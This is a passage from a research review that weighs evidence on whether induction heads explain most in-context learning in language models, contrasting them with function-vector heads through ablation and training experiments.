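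These replies confirmed that the circuit exists, but they did not test how much in-context learning it accounts for. In Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* (April 2022), Connor Leahy of the company Conjecture said that the finding from toy models "translates to the larger models." Jacob Hilton of OpenAI said the paper was "not purporting to explain the entire mechanism," which was more modest than the paper's own hypothesis.

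Neel Nanda, one of the paper's core contributors, discussed it on the podcast AXRP in February 2023, after leaving Anthropic. He still thought induction heads were the main mechanism, as far as the authors could tell. But he called the sixth argument, the extrapolation from small models to large ones, "kind of cheating." He thought the argument was correct but shouldn't have been numbered separately. He also said the strict circuit was real and important but not necessarily everything that was going on.

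### Induction heads are widespread

Nanda has since mapped the induction heads in 40 open-source models. Larger models have many more of them, although, judging by eye, he thought their share of all heads fell slightly. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examined eight small open models and found that the best head in each scored between 0.87 and 0.98 for prefix matching, whereas a random head would score about 0.01.

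*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) found induction heads in SpiritLM, a model that handles both speech and text. Half of its 50 strongest prefix-matching heads for speech were also among the 50 strongest for text, and removing the strongest heads for either substantially reduced in-context learning.

But a model can have induction heads without relying on them much. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models 500 random words and then repeated one from the middle. Qwen2.5 clearly favored the word that had followed it in the list, as an induction head would. Llama 3.1 hardly did, even though its heads had higher induction scores on average.

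### They contribute to in-context learning

The original paper had no ablations for full-scale models, and later researchers have partly addressed this. Bajaj and colleagues removed 100 induction heads from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. This substantially weakened the preference for the next word in the list in models that had shown one, whereas removing 100 random heads usually strengthened it. They also gave Llama and Qwen a few-shot task in which each example was a list of 14 letters followed by a copy of it. Removing induction heads hurt performance more than removing random ones. This is direct evidence that induction heads contribute to few-shot learning, but only on a copying task.

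In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) used a harder kind of repetition. They arranged the same few tokens into several chunks, such as "b c a" and "c b a", and repeated the chunks in random order. Here "c" is sometimes followed by "a" and sometimes by "b", so a head cannot predict the next token just by looking up what followed "c" before. It also has to take the surrounding chunk into account.

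Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters all learned to predict these sequences. Without their induction heads, the two smaller models fell to chance and the largest did much worse, though still better than chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference.

Saanum and colleagues also found that some induction heads in later layers learned to attend to the right chunk. In a text that mentioned San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, one of these heads used the context to favor "Antonio" after a sentence about the Alamo. An induction head in an early layer attended about equally to both cities. Induction heads can therefore do more than look up the last match. But the main test sequences consisted entirely of repeated patterns, so the results don't show how much these heads contribute on ordinary text.

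Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, intervened during training instead. They estimated which training texts most strengthened induction heads in models with 14 to 160 million parameters from Pythia, a family of open models. Many of these texts were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code. Repeating high-influence samples, up to 10% of the training samples, made induction heads form sooner, and leaving them out delayed or weakened the heads. The in-context learning score moved in the same direction each time. Adding or removing random samples had no such effect.

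Chen and colleagues called this direct causal evidence for the link between induction heads and in-context learning. It is the best recent support for the original claim, but the models were small and the measure was again based on loss. Repetitive text might also teach a model other ways of using its context, and the researchers acknowledged that there could still be hidden confounders.

It is also hard to use ablations to assign a fixed share of in-context learning to a few heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing a model's five strongest induction heads eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of its gain from repetition, depending on the model. The effect was smallest in two of the larger GPT-2 models, apparently because other heads compensated. In the smallest model in *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the MLP in the same layer as the top induction head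 did more damage than removing the head.

### Few-shot learning depends more on other heads

A model can't complete the prompt "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:" by copying, because the answer, "Cairo", doesn't appear in the prompt. The model has to infer that the task is to name capitals and then apply this to Egypt.

Two groups of researchers independently found that some attention heads carry a compact representation of such a task, called a function vector. To identify these function-vector heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the prompt so that the examples no longer show the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on correct prompts, and see how much this helps:

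$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar a$ is the average output of head *a* on correct prompts for the task, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer *y*. A high score means the head can restore information about the task that the shuffled examples no longer provide.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads of each kind did not overlap at all in seven of the models and overlapped by only 5–15% in the rest. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score. Removing one kind may therefore remove some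 of the other's function too.

Yin and Steinhardt tested few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt, after removing 1–20% of heads by replacing their outputs with their averages. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, as studies before 2025 had also found. The researchers then repeated the test but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy.

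In the smallest model, the two kinds of heads mattered about equally for few-shot learning, but the gap between them grew with model size. Studying only small models could easily have led to the wrong conclusion about large ones.

The comparison favors function-vector heads in one way, because researchers select them for their effect on few-shot tasks but select induction heads for how they behave on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this bias by testing on tasks they had not used to find the heads. The result is still strong evidence against the view that ordinary induction heads are responsible for most few-shot learning.

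Unlike few-shot accuracy, the in-context learning score fell more when the researchers removed induction heads than when they removed function-vector heads, in models with more than 345 million parameters. This difference shrank as models grew. The researchers concluded that the score and few-shot accuracy measure very different things, which explained much of the apparent conflict with earlier work.

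Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same split in three models of about 3 billion parameters. They also found that removing function-vector heads raised the loss early in the text and by a roughly constant amount after that, while removing induction heads raised it more and more as the text went on.

This helps explain why the score favors induction heads, since damage that is equal at the 50th and 500th tokens cancels out. In the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, removing function-vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads, even late in the text. Induction heads can therefore affect the score most without being the most important heads for predicting later tokens.

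The importance of induction heads also depends on how developers build the model. A model grown from four layers by duplicating them and a model that ran the same block of layers twice both relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did. But function-vector heads still mattered more for few-shot learning in all three.

### Training a model not to copy

Ablations show what a trained model uses, but not what it needed in order to learn. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model while removing much of the incentive to copy. Whenever a pair of neighboring tokens had already appeared in the text, training ignored the model's error on the second token. For example, predicting "leys" in a repeated "The Dursleys" would not be rewarded. This rule excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens.

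Reducing the incentive to copy worked well, though not completely. The new model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than that of a model trained normally. Only one of its 128 attention heads ever scored above 0.8 for prefix matching, compared with 12 in the normal model. In a control run, the researchers ignored the same number of tokens but chose them at random. After 5,000 steps, the control model copied almost as well as the normal one (93.5% against 93.7%), while the model with less incentive to copy reached only 13.3%.

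The researchers then tested both models on 34 few-shot tasks that called for more than copying, including translation and factual questions. Sometimes the right answer still happened to appear in one of the examples, so they also ran a version that prevented this:

| Average few-shot accuracy | Normal training | Less incentive to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Prompts that never contain the answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

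When the prompt did not contain the answer, the model that copied less did better than the normal model, and it acquired these abilities at about the same point in training. It also developed function-vector heads. Strong induction heads and the usual phase change therefore do not seem necessary for this kind of few-shot learning.

The in-context learning score, by contrast, jumped in the normal model but got worse during training in the model that copied less. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated it using only positions that copying could not predict, the normal model's jump disappeared and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. This partly supports Olsson and colleagues, because the sudden rise in their score seems to come mostly from copying. But it also means the score can miss few-shot abilities almost entirely.

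The experiment has limits. Accuracy was low on many tasks, and one induction head did become strong. The researchers saw similar trends in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, but that is still small. More complex tasks in larger models might depend on induction in ways these tasks did not.

### Can a broader definition rescue the claim?

Olsson and colleagues tested for literal copying, but they also proposed that circuits with "the same or similar mechanism" find earlier passages that resemble the current one and complete the pattern by analogy. Someone could accept all of the results above and still argue that this fuzzier kind of induction accounts for most in-context learning.

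Nanda gave a good reason to take this seriously. If a model represents similar things in similar ways, such as an English word and its French translation, a head can find relevant context by matching these representations. This is much more efficient than learning a separate rule for every pair of related words. Literal copying is the simplest case of such matching, and the context-sensitive heads that Saanum and colleagues found also fit this idea.

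However, function-vector heads don't seem to be just fuzzier induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt added function vectors to models whose prompts contained shuffled, uninformative examples, which restored most of the lost accuracy in most of the models. The vectors supplied the task even though the prompts had no useful examples to match. If we broaden the definition of an induction head to include function-vector heads, the claim holds up mainly because the term now covers a different mechanism.

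Another defense of the claim is that induction heads help function-vector heads develop. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models through training and found that induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, but no heads changed in the opposite direction. Few-shot accuracy also began to improve around when induction heads appeared.

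The researchers suggested that induction might be a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. They also considered whether these heads perform both functions, and their induction scores fall only because they also do other things. But this would not easily explain why function-vector heads with low induction scores matter so much.

Şahin and colleagues found that function-vector heads developed even when induction was weak, which counts against a strong version of the stepping-stone idea. A weaker version is still possible, because some prefix matching remained and may have been enough to help. Even if induction heads do help early in training, that would not show that they account for most in-context learning in the finished model.

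### How later papers cite it

Many later papers state the hypothesis more confidently than the 2022 paper did. Chen and colleagues, for instance, cite that paper when they describe induction heads as "considered critical" and "responsible for in-context learning capabilities". Later, they say that earlier work relied largely on observation, and they present their own experiment as the causal evidence.

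Bajaj and colleagues cite Yin and Steinhardt alongside Olsson and colleagues as evidence that induction heads are important for in-context learning. This is reasonable if "in-context learning" means the loss-based score, but Yin and Steinhardt mainly found that other heads matter more for few-shot learning. Bajaj and colleagues do mention function vectors soon afterwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* is more precise because it limits the causal claim from ablations to the attention-only model.
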